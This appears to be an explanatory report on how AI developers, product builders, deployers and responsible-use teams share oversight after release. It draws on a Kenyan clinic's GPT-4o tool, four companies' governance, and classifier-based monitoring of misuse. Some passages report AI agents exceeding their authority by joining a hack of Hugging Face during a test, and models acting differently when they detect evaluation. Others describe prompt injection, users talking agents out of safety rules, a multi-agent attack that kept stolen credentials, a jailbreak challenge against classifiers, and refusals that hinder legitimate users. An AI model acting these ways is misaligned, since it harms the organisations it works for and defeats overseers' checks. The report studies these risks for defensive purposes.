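# How model developers and responsible-use teams divide responsibility for AI after release

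## Who does what between training a model and using it

Several groups share responsibility for an artificial intelligence (AI) system once it is in use. The system is built around a model, a program that gets its behaviour from training on large amounts of data. One company trains the model. Often a second company builds it into a product, and a third, such as a bank or a hospital, uses that product to serve its customers or patients. Within each company, engineers build the system, and often other people write the rules for its use, watch for abuse and deal with the damage.

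Large models are general-purpose. The same model can draft a letter, write software or comment on a diagnosis, and many different products run on it. No developer can oversee every use of its model, and much of what goes wrong happens in those uses.

### From OpenAI to a clinic in Nairobi

Penda Health, which runs 16 primary-care clinics in and around Nairobi, uses a tool called AI Consult to check clinicians' notes for mistakes. The tool runs on GPT-4o, a model from the American company OpenAI. It is a good example to follow from start to finish because researchers have published its problems as well as its successes.

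OpenAI trained GPT-4o and describes the stages in its *GPT-4o System Card*, a 2024 document on the model's abilities and risks. The model first learns from data that includes images, audio and video. In "post-training", OpenAI then adjusts it towards the behaviour people prefer, and testers attack the result to find its faults, a practice known as red-teaming. The medical testing consisted mostly of exam questions. The *GPT-4o System Card* reports that the new model beat its predecessor on 21 of 22 text-based evaluations. On questions from the US medical licensing exam, it scored 89%, up from 78%. These evaluations tested clinical knowledge and did not involve real patients.

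Other companies use OpenAI's model through an API, which lets their software send text to the model and get text back. OpenAI keeps the model itself, monitors use, and enforces its usage policy, the rules on what customers and users may do.

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes how Penda and the supplier of its electronic medical records turned the model into a product. OpenAI paid for the study, and several of its staff are co-authors. The builders wrote a prompt, a standing set of instructions sent to the model with each patient's notes, and did not retrain the model. The prompt included Penda's circumstances, summaries of clinical guidelines and examples of what deserves a green, yellow or red flag. A red flag interrupts the clinician, who must acknowledge it before continuing but may then ignore it.

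Penda's quality and IT staff tested the tool before launch and found several faults. In one, dismissing a red alert triggered a new check on half-written notes, which could produce another red alert, and so on. Other problems appeared only in live use. When many clinicians worked at once, replies came too slowly to be useful, which Penda's staff discovered only by watching clinicians in person. They rewrote the code and cut the average wait to under three seconds. Clinicians were also leaving red alerts unresolved almost as often as a comparison group whose alerts were logged but never displayed. After Penda introduced coaching and individual scores, clinicians began to act on more of the alerts.

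It is less clear whether patients benefited. Independent physicians rated a sample of visits for Korom and colleagues and found that clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, a later randomised trial of 9,691 patients by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, also found better notes and treatment plans with the tool. But treatment failed for 2.2% of patients with the tool and 2.0% without it. After statistical adjustment, the estimate favoured the tool, though the difference could have been due to chance. One clinician nevertheless told Michigan Public (2026), an American radio station, that without the tool she would have sent home a child who turned out to need a specialist.

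### The roles and their names

| Role | What it does | In the Penda case |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Trains a model and decides what goes into it | OpenAI |
| Application builder | Turns a model into a product for a particular job | Penda and its records supplier |
| Deployer | Uses an AI system under its own authority | Penda |
| End user | Works with the system directly | The clinician |
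| Affected person | Lives with the result, often without touching the system | The patient |

Writers disagree on these names, especially "deployer". In the EU's 2024 AI Act, the deployer is the organisation that uses the system, such as a hospital. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, use "deployer" for the company in the middle that adapts the model, and call the hospital the "user". *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (2025) also puts deployers in the middle, and its example is Cursor, a coding product that combines several developers' models with its own instructions and tools. This report uses the Act's meaning and calls a company like Cursor an "application builder".

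The Act also defines a "provider" as whoever develops an AI system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) explains that the law gives providers of general-purpose models different duties from providers of the systems that run on them. If the Act applied in Nairobi, OpenAI would be a model provider, and Penda would probably be both a system provider and a deployer.

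One company often has more than one role. Alibaba, the Chinese technology company, trains open-weight models and also charges customers to run them on its own cloud. *Identifying the Supply Chain of AI for Trustworthiness and Risk Management* (2025) treats hosting as a separate role. Anyone can download an open-weight model's parameters and run it outside the developer's control, so the host may be a company the developer has never dealt with.

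An organisation can also change role without noticing. A hospital that fine-tunes a model, training it further on its own data, becomes a developer of sorts, according to *Ensure Accountability Across the AI Lifecycle and Value Chain* (2024) from NTIA, the US telecommunications agency. Under the *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025), a hospital that makes a substantial change of this kind should consider following the testing and documentation advice meant for the original developer.

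NIST, the US standards agency, avoids the naming problem by sorting tasks instead of organisations. *Appendix A* to its AI Risk Management Framework lists design, development, deployment, operation and monitoring, and testing, and the same people appear under several headings. This is probably closer to how a place like Penda works.

### Two divisions of labour

People who talk about "dividing responsibility for AI" may mean between teams or between companies, so it helps to ask which.

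Within a developer, researchers and engineers train the model, while a responsible-use team governs how people use it after release. Companies give that team different names, such as Safeguards, Trust and Safety, or the Office of Responsible AI. Testers may form a separate group. NIST's *Audience* (2023), a chapter of the same framework, which the agency is now revising, recommends separating the people who build and use models from the people who verify them. Deployers also divide the work. At Penda, for example, IT staff helped build AI Consult, and clinical quality leaders tracked whether anyone heeded its alerts.

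Between companies, the division of responsibility follows the supply chain from developer to application builder to deployer. Teams within a company share a boss, so if OpenAI's monitoring staff find a fault in a model, somebody at OpenAI can order a repair. Penda cannot give OpenAI orders, but it can complain, rely on its contract or switch supplier. Switching is fairly easy because AI Consult is designed to work with any capable model. OpenAI could cut off Penda's access, but it cannot make a clinician in Nairobi read an alert.

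Most of the research is about people inside companies. In *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry*, Deng, Balayn and colleagues (2026) reviewed 161 studies of practitioners and found that responsible AI work has become more professional and more routine. Practitioners still lacked training and support from their organisations, and their toolkits and guidelines often did not fit their product or industry. Only nine of the studies included anyone from Asia, so the findings largely reflect Western practice.

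### What goes wrong after release

A developer can do a lot in training to reduce behaviour that is bad almost everywhere, but far less when the same behaviour is harmless in one setting and harmful in another.

Training helps most against deliberate misuse. Suppose a fraudster asks a chatbot for a hundred emails in the voice of a bank, each asking the reader to confirm a password. The developer can train the model to refuse, and its responsible-use team can close the account. The setting still matters somewhat, since a bank's security staff might want the same emails for an employee exercise.

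Errors that arise because a model's advice doesn't suit the setting are harder for a developer to train away. Early in the rollout, Penda used clinicians' feedback to stop AI Consult from asking for patient history that Penda's clinics do not routinely collect and for diagnostic tests they do not have. That advice might have been good in a well-equipped hospital. Agweyu and colleagues warn that models learn largely from the records of rich countries' health systems and may fit poorer ones badly. OpenAI could not have fixed this problem for every clinic through training, because the right advice depends on which tests a clinic can run.

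Other harms affect people who never used the system. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026) opens with a hypothetical bank where a human employee and an AI model, working as a lending team, have been rejecting qualified applicants from a legally protected group. A developer can test a model for bias, but the fairness of a bank's lending also depends on who applies, what data the bank gives the model and how its loan officers use the output.

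The last kind involves agents, systems that take a goal from a person and then choose and carry out the steps themselves. An agent can exceed its authority while pursuing exactly the goal it was given. Reed and colleagues cite a July 2026 report in *The Times* about an OpenAI agent that hacked Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI agents, found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined in (August 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...*). The agents were supposed to be taking a cybersecurity test as part of OpenAI's own testing, with no customer involved. A deployer that gives an agent access to its payments or customer records takes on a similar risk, and is partly responsible for setting the limits of the agent's authority.

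### Why testing before release cannot settle it

Developers test for all of these, but they lack some of the knowledge needed to test for errors that arise when a model is used in an unsuitable setting. Reed and colleagues write that developers understand their models' limitations and known failure modes but not how people will use the models. The organisations that use the models know the setting but may not know the failure modes. A score of 89% on an American licensing exam does not show how often a model will recommend a test that a clinic in Nairobi cannot run.

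NTIA recommends that developers tell deployers about intended uses and that deployers report back on actual effects. This would help, but Reed and colleagues give three reasons why warnings fail to reach the organisation that needs them, and better sharing addresses only one, commercial secrecy. A supplier may also not know that it has created a risk, and some risks come from the way the parts interact, so they appear only when the whole system is in use. Penda's slow replies look like an example of this last kind. Penda knew its own clinics well and had tested thoroughly, but it discovered the problem only when enough clinicians were using the tool at the same time.

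More testing would narrow the gap but not close it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that models can use shortcuts to pass multiple-choice tests, that benchmark scores do not reliably predict real-world behaviour, and that uses are too varied for anyone to design a test for every failure. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in the NIST report *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, add that a model can respond differently to the same input, and that some models have detected that they were being evaluated and so may behave differently when they are not. *Making AI Evaluation Deployment Relevant Through Context Specification* (2026) attributes much of the harm to how staff adapt to a system, misuse it or rely on it too heavily, and a test of the model alone does not cover this. Early testing is still useful. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026)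 acknowledges that it catches certain classes of failure, as it did at Penda.

The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, told NTIA that regulators should focus on the organisations that operate AI systems, because they make the decisions that matter most to society. Other commenters wanted to hold developers accountable, because developers make the critical early choices and have knowledge that others lack. Reed and colleagues, whose research Microsoft funded, think that making any one party fully responsible leaves it liable for things it can neither know nor control. That seems right given the evidence from Penda, although the conclusion also suits Microsoft, which operates at several points in the chain.

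### Who can see, who can act, who answers

For every control, from a monitoring system to an appeals process, three questions clarify most of the division of responsibility: who can see the problem, who can act on it, and who answers for it. Often no single party has both knowledge of a problem and control over it. Reed and colleagues cite two legal scholars, Henry Fraser and Nicolas Suzor, who argue that accountability is coherent only when the responsible party has both at the same time.

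At Penda, managers could see when clinicians ignored alerts because they had access to the records of more than 8,000 model calls a day, and they could respond by coaching staff or rewriting the prompt. OpenAI could change the model but could not observe consultations. Clinicians made the final decision, so they had to judge the advice. In the trial by Agweyu and colleagues, experts reviewed 1,000 red alerts and rated 42 unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinicians had to recognize such alerts during consultations that typically lasted 11 minutes.

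The imaginary bank does worse. Its auditors can see the pattern of refusals, but a rejected applicant can see only her own. The vendor could change the model but says it only "recommended" outcomes. The loan officer says she followed the workflow, and the compliance unit cannot find any single decision that caused the harm. Real organisations have not settled even the first of the three questions, "Who monitors?" Rao and colleagues still list it as open after consulting about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies.

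## How AI companies organise responsible-use teams

Anthropic, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta have each published some description of who inside the company governs the use of its AI. Anthropic has one team for this, while Microsoft has a central office and a network of staff in its product groups. OpenAI's rules are clearest on the most severe risks, which go to a series of committees. Meta now uses software for the first review of most new products. These descriptions come mostly from the companies themselves, so they are a better guide to how governance is designed than to how it works day to day.

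### Anthropic's Safeguards team

According to Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025), the company, which develops the Claude models, has a Safeguards team of specialists in policy, enforcement, product, data science, threat intelligence and engineering. The team writes the usage policy, considering five kinds of harm (physical, psychological, economic, societal, and harm to a person's autonomy) and how likely and widespread each might be. Outside experts on subjects such as terrorism and child safety suggest areas of concern, and the team then tests the policy by trying difficult prompts on the model.

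What the team does with a finding depends on the problem. Before the 2024 US election, the team and an outside partner, the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, tested when Claude might give out-of-date information. The team then added a banner to the Claude app that directed people with voting questions to a reliable source, which didn't require retraining the model. Other tests showed that spammers could benefit from a tool that lets Claude operate a computer. Before launching the tool, the team built new ways to detect this misuse and an option to switch the tool off for suspicious accounts.

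Other findings go back into training. Safeguards staff and the fine-tuning teams, who adjust the model's behaviour, discuss what Claude should and shouldn't do. If an evaluation finds harmful answers, the two groups can update the reward model, which scores answers during training to steer Claude towards high-scoring ones. ThroughLine, which provides online crisis support, helped the Safeguards team work out how a model should respond to someone who mentions self-harm. Anthropic passed the advice to its training team so that Claude would not simply refuse to discuss the subject.

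At Anthropic, building a model and governing its use overlap. The staff who find abuse after release, through account investigations and classifiers (models that flag breaches of the usage policy), can ask for changes to the model itself. The same team also writes the policy, advises on training and tests whether the model follows the policy, so to some extent it checks its own work. Claude models grade the answers in those tests, with people as an additional check. For the most dangerous subjects, such as biological weapons, Anthropic tests with governments and private companies.

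Anthropic says that discussions with its Safeguards team help to "inform decisions" about the model's traits, but does not claim that the team controls training. The company does not explain in the post what happens if the fine-tuning teams disagree with Safeguards, or whether Safeguards can delay a launch.

### Microsoft's Responsible AI Standard

Microsoft has a harder job because it trains models, runs a platform on which customers build their own products, sells applications such as Copilot, and also uses AI in its own offices. Its internal rulebook, the Responsible AI Standard, dates from 2019. More than 80 employees from over 30 teams have now rewritten it, and Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2026) describes the new version.

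The Developer Chapter covers what Microsoft builds. Some requirements apply to every model, platform service and application. Others apply only in certain situations, for example to agents or to chatbots that hold long personal conversations and might leave users emotionally attached. Microsoft's *Responsible AI in 2026* (2026) explains that the strictest measures include those for systems with the most significant cyber capabilities. Microsoft has also added its first Deployer Chapter, which covers applications it gets from other companies for its employees or website visitors.

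Under Microsoft's Deployer Chapter, a team that wants to put another company's chatbot on a support page first reads the developer's documentation to learn what the chatbot is for, where it fails and how people might misuse it. If Microsoft doesn't bar that category of use, the team assesses the plan's risks, tries to reduce them, and records the remaining risks and its reasons for going ahead. It also trains the chatbot's supervisors, who must be able to override or halt it. After launch, the team watches for faults and reports them to the developer where appropriate. NTIA recommends much the same exchange of information between companies, and Microsoft's internal rule requires its own teams to do their part.

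It is too early to judge how well the rule works. Microsoft gives four examples of responsible use in its own business, but all four involve Microsoft products, which come under the Developer Chapter. In one, the human resources department uses Copilot to summarise employees' cases and draft replies, which HR advisers review and finalise. Microsoft reports that the department handled 20% more cases and that 72% of advisers used the tool each month, but it gives no figure for wrong answers.

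Ask Microsoft, an agent that answers customers' questions about Microsoft products, has a clearer rule for stopping deployment. The teams that build and deploy it run automated tests of whether its answers are safe and match their sources, and those same teams halt deployment if the results fall short.

People at several levels of Microsoft put the Standard into effect. The Responsible AI Council, led by president Brad Smith and chief technology officer Kevin Scott, is at the top and holds quarterly oversight meetings. Its members are corporate vice presidents from every area of the business. Division leaders put policy changes into practice and work with responsible AI "champions" in the product groups, who help colleagues follow the Standard day to day. The company's responsible AI leaders also brief a board committee.

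### Copilot Cowork's review

Microsoft's Office of Responsible AI, a central team, runs an extra review for high-impact systems under a programme called Sensitive Uses. A system needs this review if its foreseeable use or misuse could:

- affect someone's legal status or life opportunities, as a system that sets priorities for healthcare could;
- cause significant physical or psychological injury, which is a concern with safety alerts in factories;
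- restrict human rights, as computer vision in public spaces could restrict the right to assemble.

Copilot Cowork, an agent that works inside a company's Microsoft 365 account, went through this review before its release in 2026. An employee describes a task in ordinary language, and Cowork might send the emails or schedule the meeting. Microsoft attributes the review to the product's "agentic capabilities", which are not among the three triggers. Someone may have seen a risk to people's livelihoods in an agent with access to office email, or the reviewers may just read the criteria broadly. More than 30% of the year's Sensitive Uses cases involved agents or other autonomous features.

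The Sensitive Uses team first worked with Microsoft's AI Red Team to identify what could go wrong. According to Microsoft's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), these professional testers work independently of product teams. They test high-risk products by hand, while developers generally test the others. For Cowork, the concerns included harmful content, mistakes, and users persuading the agent to ignore its safety rules. Another was that an attacker could hide commands in a web page or email, and the agent might follow them as if they came from its user.

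The team developing Cowork then ran the tests. Microsoft reports "a higher degree of resistance" to these problems, but gives no scores and does not say what it compared Cowork with.

The developers made Cowork get the user's approval before sending or changing anything, unless the original instructions already gave permission. They also limited it to data the user can access and made it refuse requests to evaluate individual employees' performance. Microsoft offered Cowork through an early-access programme in late March 2026, collected feedback, and made it generally available in June.

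Copilot Health, which answers medical questions using a person's own health records and wearable data, had a narrower release. Members of the public and more than 250 clinicians evaluated it. Microsoft then released it to selected American adults in May 2026, because its user research had covered that group.

Neither review ended in a refusal. Between July 2025 and June 2026, Microsoft carried out more than 450 Sensitive Uses reviews, close to a quarter of all it had done since 2019. It also did nearly 2,500 reviews of generative AI products and features in the same period. These counts do not show how many launches the reviewers changed or stopped. The Cowork case shows what a review can involve, but Microsoft does not identify who gave the final approval.

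### OpenAI's committees

OpenAI has set out more clearly who decides, at least for the most serious risks, such as help with a biological or cyber attack. Under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a Safety Advisory Group of leaders from across the company recommends the safeguards a model needs. The company's leadership can approve or reject the recommendation, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the decision. If a model under development reaches the highest danger level, Critical, OpenAI requires safeguards during development too, whether or not it plans a release. OpenAI still described this framework as the foundation of its approach in May 2026, when it published a second document to show how its practices fit new laws in California and the EU (OpenAI, 2026).

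The advisers can't block a launch, but the executives and the board committee above them can. The committee can delay a major release until OpenAI has resolved safety concerns (OpenAI, 2025), so its membership matters. Its original members included Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and several senior employees. Altman later left it, and Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, became chair, according to *Top OpenAI catastrophic risk official steps down abruptly*. When OpenAI restructured, the attorneys general of California and Delaware secured a commitment that directors would consider only the company's mission in safety and security decisions, according to the campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026). This should prevent directors from weighing a delay against lost revenue.

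In an update on its safety practices, OpenAI announced that it had reorganised the research, safety and policy teams below the committee so that they would work more closely together. More recently, Goryachev (2026) wrote in *OpenAI's IPO Push Dissolved Its Catastrophic-Risk Safety Team* that OpenAI had dissolved its Preparedness team, which tested whether models could aid biological or cyber attacks, and had moved the work into other groups. The account is a blog post based on a *Financial Times* report, so it warrants some caution. If it is right, the committees may still have the same powers, but the people who supply their evidence no longer have a team of their own. That could weaken the evidence, depending on whom they now answer to.

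### Meta's automated reviews

Meta conducts tens of thousands of risk and compliance reviews a year, according to Michel Protti, its chief compliance and privacy officer for product, in *How AI Is Ushering in the Next Era of Risk Review* (2026). The reviews look for privacy, safety, security and legal problems in any new product or feature, whether or not it uses AI.

NPR's *Meta plans to replace humans with AI to assess privacy* (2025) reported, from internal documents, that Meta would soon automate up to 90% of its risk assessments, nearly all of which people had previously done. Product teams would fill in a questionnaire and receive an "instant decision" listing the risks and the fixes required before launch. Meta replied that it was automating only low-risk decisions, but NPR found in the documents that the company was also considering automation in sensitive areas. Products in the EU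 would keep a separate review process, according to The Decoder's *Meta plans to automate 90% of its internal risk and data protection*.

Sherman, who spoke for Meta in IAPP's *Meta's risk assessment updates look toward holistic approach*, denied that AI was making any risk decisions. He said people had reviewed the decisions they were already making and written down what they could in advance, so that a system could apply it automatically.

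This defence is fair where a clear rule exists. If staff decide that every feature that collects a user's location needs a consent screen, software can check for the screen without anyone losing control. The defence is weaker when a product causes a problem nobody foresaw. Part of the human reviewers' job was to debate what unforeseen effects a change might have, and a questionnaire can only cover effects someone has already thought of.

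By March 2026 the system had a larger role. Protti writes that AI does a first pass in most cases and can spot problems while engineers are still writing the code. Experts check its accuracy and concentrate on new or high-impact cases. Earlier warnings probably help, since faults are easier to fix before the product is finished. But experts can concentrate on new or high-impact cases only if the first pass identifies them, and Protti gives no figures for the risks it misses.

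Microsoft has automated a smaller part of the process. Its employees answer a few factual questions about a planned release, and software directs them to the requirements that apply. Microsoft has added quality checks on this sorting, which are important because a wrong answer could leave a risky product with requirements that are too light.

### The four companies compared

| Company | Who writes the rules | Who can block or delay a launch | Who oversees the work | Where findings go |
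|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Safeguards writes the usage policy | Its 2025 post does not say | Its 2025 post does not say | Training, instructions to the model, detection tools |
| Microsoft | Staff from many teams wrote the Standard; the Office of Responsible AI defines restricted uses | The Standard bars restricted uses; some product teams halt their own launches | Responsible AI Council; a board committee is briefed | Product safeguards, internal guidance, tests of later models |
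| OpenAI (severe risks only) | Safety Advisory Group oversees the framework | Leadership decides; a board committee can delay | Board's Safety and Security Committee | Safeguards before release, or during development at the Critical level |
| Meta | Staff write rules that software applies | Reviews set fixes that teams must make before launch | Chief compliance and privacy officer for product | Product design and code |

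The table compares slightly different things, because OpenAI's committees deal with catastrophic risks and Meta's reviews cover ordinary product features. Even so, the hardest thing to determine from it is who can stop a launch, because companies describe their tests in detail but are much vaguer about who can act on a bad result.

The companies also differ in whether findings change the model itself or only the safeguards around it. Anthropic describes the most direct route from findings back into training. Microsoft does some of this work before training, and it removed violent and abusive pictures from the data for its image models. Later findings tend to lead to changes in the safeguards. Testers of MAI-Image-1 noticed that a request for "people jumping on a trampoline" could produce pictures of children, even though the request didn't mention them. The team made the safety filter more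 sensitive and accepted that it would also block some harmless pictures. MAI-Image-2 started with the same set of safeguards. A filter is quicker to change than a model, but it protects only the products that use it.

### How much authority the teams have

Research with practitioners suggests that responsible AI staff often have less authority than an organisation chart implies. In more than 120 of the 161 studies reviewed by Deng and colleagues, companies gave responsible AI work a lower priority than other AI development. Staff described small teams and insecure jobs. They often had to fit their checks into a timetable set by the model developers or the product team, and in some studies this left time for only a superficial test for bias. Leaders frequently resisted calls for responsible AI work when it would cost money or delay a launch. Five of the nine authors work at Microsoft Research,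 and the findings reflect poorly on large technology companies.

There are signs of improvement. Studies from 2024 and 2025 describe more dedicated posts, and some companies now count good documentation towards an employee's performance targets. One researcher interviewed the same 26 practitioners in 2020 and 2023, and they felt the field had come to take AI ethics more seriously. But responsible AI still had far fewer staff than core development, and start-ups had even less capacity for the work.

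Product managers are close to the launch decision but usually have other targets to meet. *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers* (2025) draws on 25 interviews and a global survey of more than 300 people in product management roles. The managers saw themselves as "guardrails" rather than "gatekeepers" in ethical decisions about generative AI. They seem to have thought they could keep a product on course but that stopping it was not their job. Many were unsure what responsible AI required, and feeling that responsibility was spread among many people made them less likely to act. Where leaders were committed and the organisation had clear principles, some responsible practices were up to 14 times more likely. Because this result comes from a survey, it may partly reflect conscientious managers being better at noticing what their leaders say about ethics.

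*Responsible AI Practices* (Ruster, 2025), a literature review, describes a 2023 study of software engineers who could identify ethical problems without a checklist but lacked the power to fix them. Some stayed quiet because they could not afford to lose their jobs, feared being blacklisted, or had visas that depended on their employer. A 2021 interview study found that responsible AI work often relied on whatever time and influence an individual happened to have. Review boards and a formal way to raise concerns with senior staff helped.

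Pressure from outside the company can give these teams more influence, partly because product teams find it harder to argue with a regulator than with a colleague about whether a review is worth the delay. In the studies reviewed by Deng and colleagues, practitioners won support by pointing to existing or expected regulation, and customer requests helped advance work on explaining models. Current and former Meta employees told NPR that privacy reviews became a requirement there as a result of the company's 2012 agreement with the Federal Trade Commission, an American regulator.

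### Separate teams and embedded staff

The main argument for a separate team is independence. Developers with a launch date have a reason to interpret ambiguous test results favourably, so NIST's advice to have other people verify the model makes sense. The other argument is specialist skill, since few product groups can employ their own experts in child safety or threat intelligence. Even standard tools require more training than many developers have. In one study that Deng and colleagues cite, practitioners ran every fairness measure in a toolkit without understanding what the measures meant, then picked some to argue that their model was fair.

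A separate team also has drawbacks, and embedding the work with developers addresses some of them. Outsiders may not understand the product and may arrive late, when it is harder to change. Staff with a background in law or ethics often struggle to turn principles into instructions engineers can follow, and engineers have trouble explaining their test results to compliance staff. Someone who works in the product group every day can translate between them. Ruster notes that checklists also work best when they fit the way a team already operates and the organisation's culture supports them. Anthropic's Safeguards team probably owes much of its influence on training to its regular work with the fine-tuning teams.

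But embedded staff work to the product group's deadlines and can easily come to share its view of what is urgent. They may also see only their own part of the system. Ruster cites research on AI developers who readily acknowledged harms but considered them somebody else's job.

Microsoft's mixed approach looks sensible on this evidence. Champions and developers handle ordinary products, and an independent Red Team tests the high-risk ones. Embedded staff are well placed to find a problem early and fix it. Someone who will not suffer for a missed deadline should make the final decision on a risky launch, and OpenAI's board committee comes closest to that on paper.

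No one has shown that either arrangement prevents more harm. Most of the 161 studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed were based on interviews, with an average of 27 participants, and only two included a controlled experiment. Interviews are a good way to learn whether staff feel ignored, but to find out whether a review team makes products safer, researchers would need the companies' records of what reviewers asked for, what the product teams did about it, and what went wrong after launch.

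## How use is monitored and rules are enforced

After a launch, a responsible-use team learns most about a model from its traffic, meaning what people ask for and what the model answers. There is too much traffic for people to read it all. Anthropic's classifiers, for example, have to process trillions of tokens, the short pieces of text that a model works with. So software does most of the monitoring and much of the enforcement, and people see a small share of the cases.

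### From a request to a closed account

A fraudster might want a hundred emails that sound like they come from a bank. When his first request reaches Claude, several classifiers examine it at the same time. These classifiers are also Claude models, which Anthropic has instructed or specially trained to detect particular kinds of rule violations. One might look for spam and another for malware.

Most requests aren't flagged, and Claude answers them as usual. If a classifier flags a request as possible spam, the system can add a warning to Claude's standing instructions to steer it toward a safer answer. For example, someone who requests a phishing email might get a customer notice that doesn't ask for a password. In a narrow set of cases, the system stops Claude from responding at all.

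These checks have to be quick because the user is waiting. Anthropic also runs slower classifiers after the exchange. Its *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), which covers protections against help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, explains that these offline classifiers can outperform the real-time ones because they have more time and computing power. They can't block an answer the user already has, but they can find attempts that the real-time checks missed.

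The next step is to combine the signals from each account. One email asking a customer to check a payment could be legitimate, but a hundred of them, sent in the names of six banks from an account opened yesterday, are probably fraudulent. Anthropic's staff investigate patterns of violations and compare an account's activity with normal use, for example to spot a sudden jump in volume.

Anthropic's *Preventing and monitoring model misuse*, an older, undated statement, describes rules and thresholds that trigger automatic action or queue a case for human review. Reviewers decide the borderline cases and audit the classifiers to check whether they sort content correctly. Anthropic may then warn the user, suspend the account or close it, and a banned user can appeal.

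A bank's security team might request phishing emails for a staff exercise in the same words a fraudster would use. A human reviewer would be more likely than a classifier to recognize the team's request as legitimate, because the reviewer can also consider who holds the account and what else they have used it for.

### Misuse that no single message shows

Some misuse is visible only across many conversations. Suppose someone uses one account to ask for a short comment on a local election in the voice of a retired teacher, then one in the voice of a nurse, then several hundred more. Any one of these requests could come from a novelist, but together they look like an attempt to fake public opinion.

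Anthropic uses a technique called hierarchical summarisation to work out what an account is doing overall. A model first summarises each interaction, and the system then analyses the summaries together. Summaries lose detail, but keeping each conversation to a few lines makes it possible to compare weeks of activity. Anthropic uses the method to monitor for possible cyberattacks and to monitor the tool that lets Claude operate a computer.

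Detecting stolen credentials also depends more on the pattern of requests than on any single message. Business customers connect to Claude with a key, a code that identifies their account, and a thief who obtains one can send many requests in the customer's name. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* (2026) points out that such requests look ordinary individually. The customer may also have used the account responsibly for years, so its record gives no warning.

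Agents make monitoring harder because they can divide the work among themselves. In September 2026, Anthropic published a threat report describing an operation against roughly 50 organisations. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data*, one AI agent assigned attack tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials from one session to the next. A check on any one agent would have covered only part of the attack.

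Anthropic also looks for evidence outside its own systems. Its investigators follow social media, messaging platforms and hacker forums, and the company pays outside firms to watch for leaked keys and newly circulating ways to defeat its safeguards. This can reveal a problem before it appears in the traffic, though it depends on people talking about what they are doing.

### Refusals learned in training

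Developers can also train a model to refuse requests itself. This needs no separate classifier, and it applies wherever the model is deployed, including at a company that does no monitoring of its own. But the model normally has access only to the current conversation. It can't detect that the same person made the same request from twenty other accounts, and it can't close any of them.

Trained refusals also take longer to change than filters, because the developer has to retest the model in case the change made something else worse. Anthropic estimates that a team can often fix a weakness in a classifier in one to ten days. Attacks that reveal a fundamental flaw may require new defences that take weeks or months to build.

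Both methods hinder some legitimate users. If a developer makes the model more cautious about bank emails, it becomes less helpful to everyone who uses it, including the bank's own security staff. A classifier can also block harmless work, but the developer can switch it off for a particular customer. Anthropic does this for some organisations whose work requires it, after manually checking that they are legitimate, comply with its policies and keep their information secure. These exemptions are also risky, and the outside firms that look for leaked keys focus particularly on those from exempted organisations.

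Some evidence suggests that classifiers make misuse harder. In a public challenge, Anthropic invited people to get answers to eight questions about chemical weapons from a model guarded by an early version of its classifiers. Of the 339 participants who got past the classifiers on the first question, only four did so on all eight. Those four needed at least 33 hours each, and 50 on average. The answers participants got were also usually less detailed than an unguarded model's would have been.

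Those results may make the system that customers use look more robust than it is. Anthropic runs smaller classifiers in production and aims for fewer false alarms than in the challenge, and it acknowledges that this might make the system less robust. It could have kept the stricter version, but that would have taken more computing power and wrongly refused more chemistry students.

### Why most alarms are false

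Even a very accurate classifier produces mostly false alarms when the thing it looks for is rare. Suppose a service has 100 million conversations a day, of which 1,000 break the rules. Its classifier catches 95% of those and wrongly flags only 0.1% of the others. These numbers are invented, but this accuracy would be good for most real classifiers. Each day, the classifier would correctly flag 950 conversations and wrongly flag about 100,000.

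The classifier catches 950 of the 1,000 bad conversations. It also flags 0.1% of the 99,999,000 harmless ones, or about 100,000, so fewer than 1% of the flagged conversations are bad.

A second check could then look only at the flagged conversations, keeping 90% of the true alarms and 1% of the false ones.

| Stage | Bad conversations | Harmless conversations | Share that are bad |
|---|---|---|---|
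| All traffic | 1,000 | 99,999,000 | 0.001% |
| After the first classifier | 950 | About 100,000 | 0.9% |
| After the second check | 855 | About 1,000 | 46% |

If a reviewer needs five minutes per case, the first list would take more than 1,000 people working eight-hour days, and the second about 20. Reviewers would probably also do better work on the second list, because people who see a hundred false alarms for each real case soon stop expecting real ones.

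The second check drops 95 bad conversations that the first classifier caught. With the 50 that the first one missed, the total missed almost triples to 145. The second check also works this well only if it makes different mistakes from the first. A second classifier that reads the same message in the same way will tend to repeat the first one's errors, so it helps to add new evidence such as account history.

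The share of flags that are correct also depends on how common the misuse is. If 100,000 of the 100 million conversations broke the rules, about half of the flags from the first classifier alone would be correct. A team could reasonably send spam flags straight to reviewers but still need several filters for rarer misuse, such as weapons work.

It makes sense to reserve stronger action for cases with stronger evidence. Steering an answer after a single flag does little harm if the flag is wrong, since the user just gets a slightly more cautious reply. Closing accounts on the same evidence would punish users for about 105 harmless conversations for every one that broke the rules. Human reviewers are most useful after the automatic filters, on cases that are still uncertain and where a mistake would be serious.

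### What the published figures show

Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026, according to its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026). It had banned 1.45 million in the previous six months. The January to June total averages about 63,000 accounts a day, so it is very unlikely that people reviewed each one.

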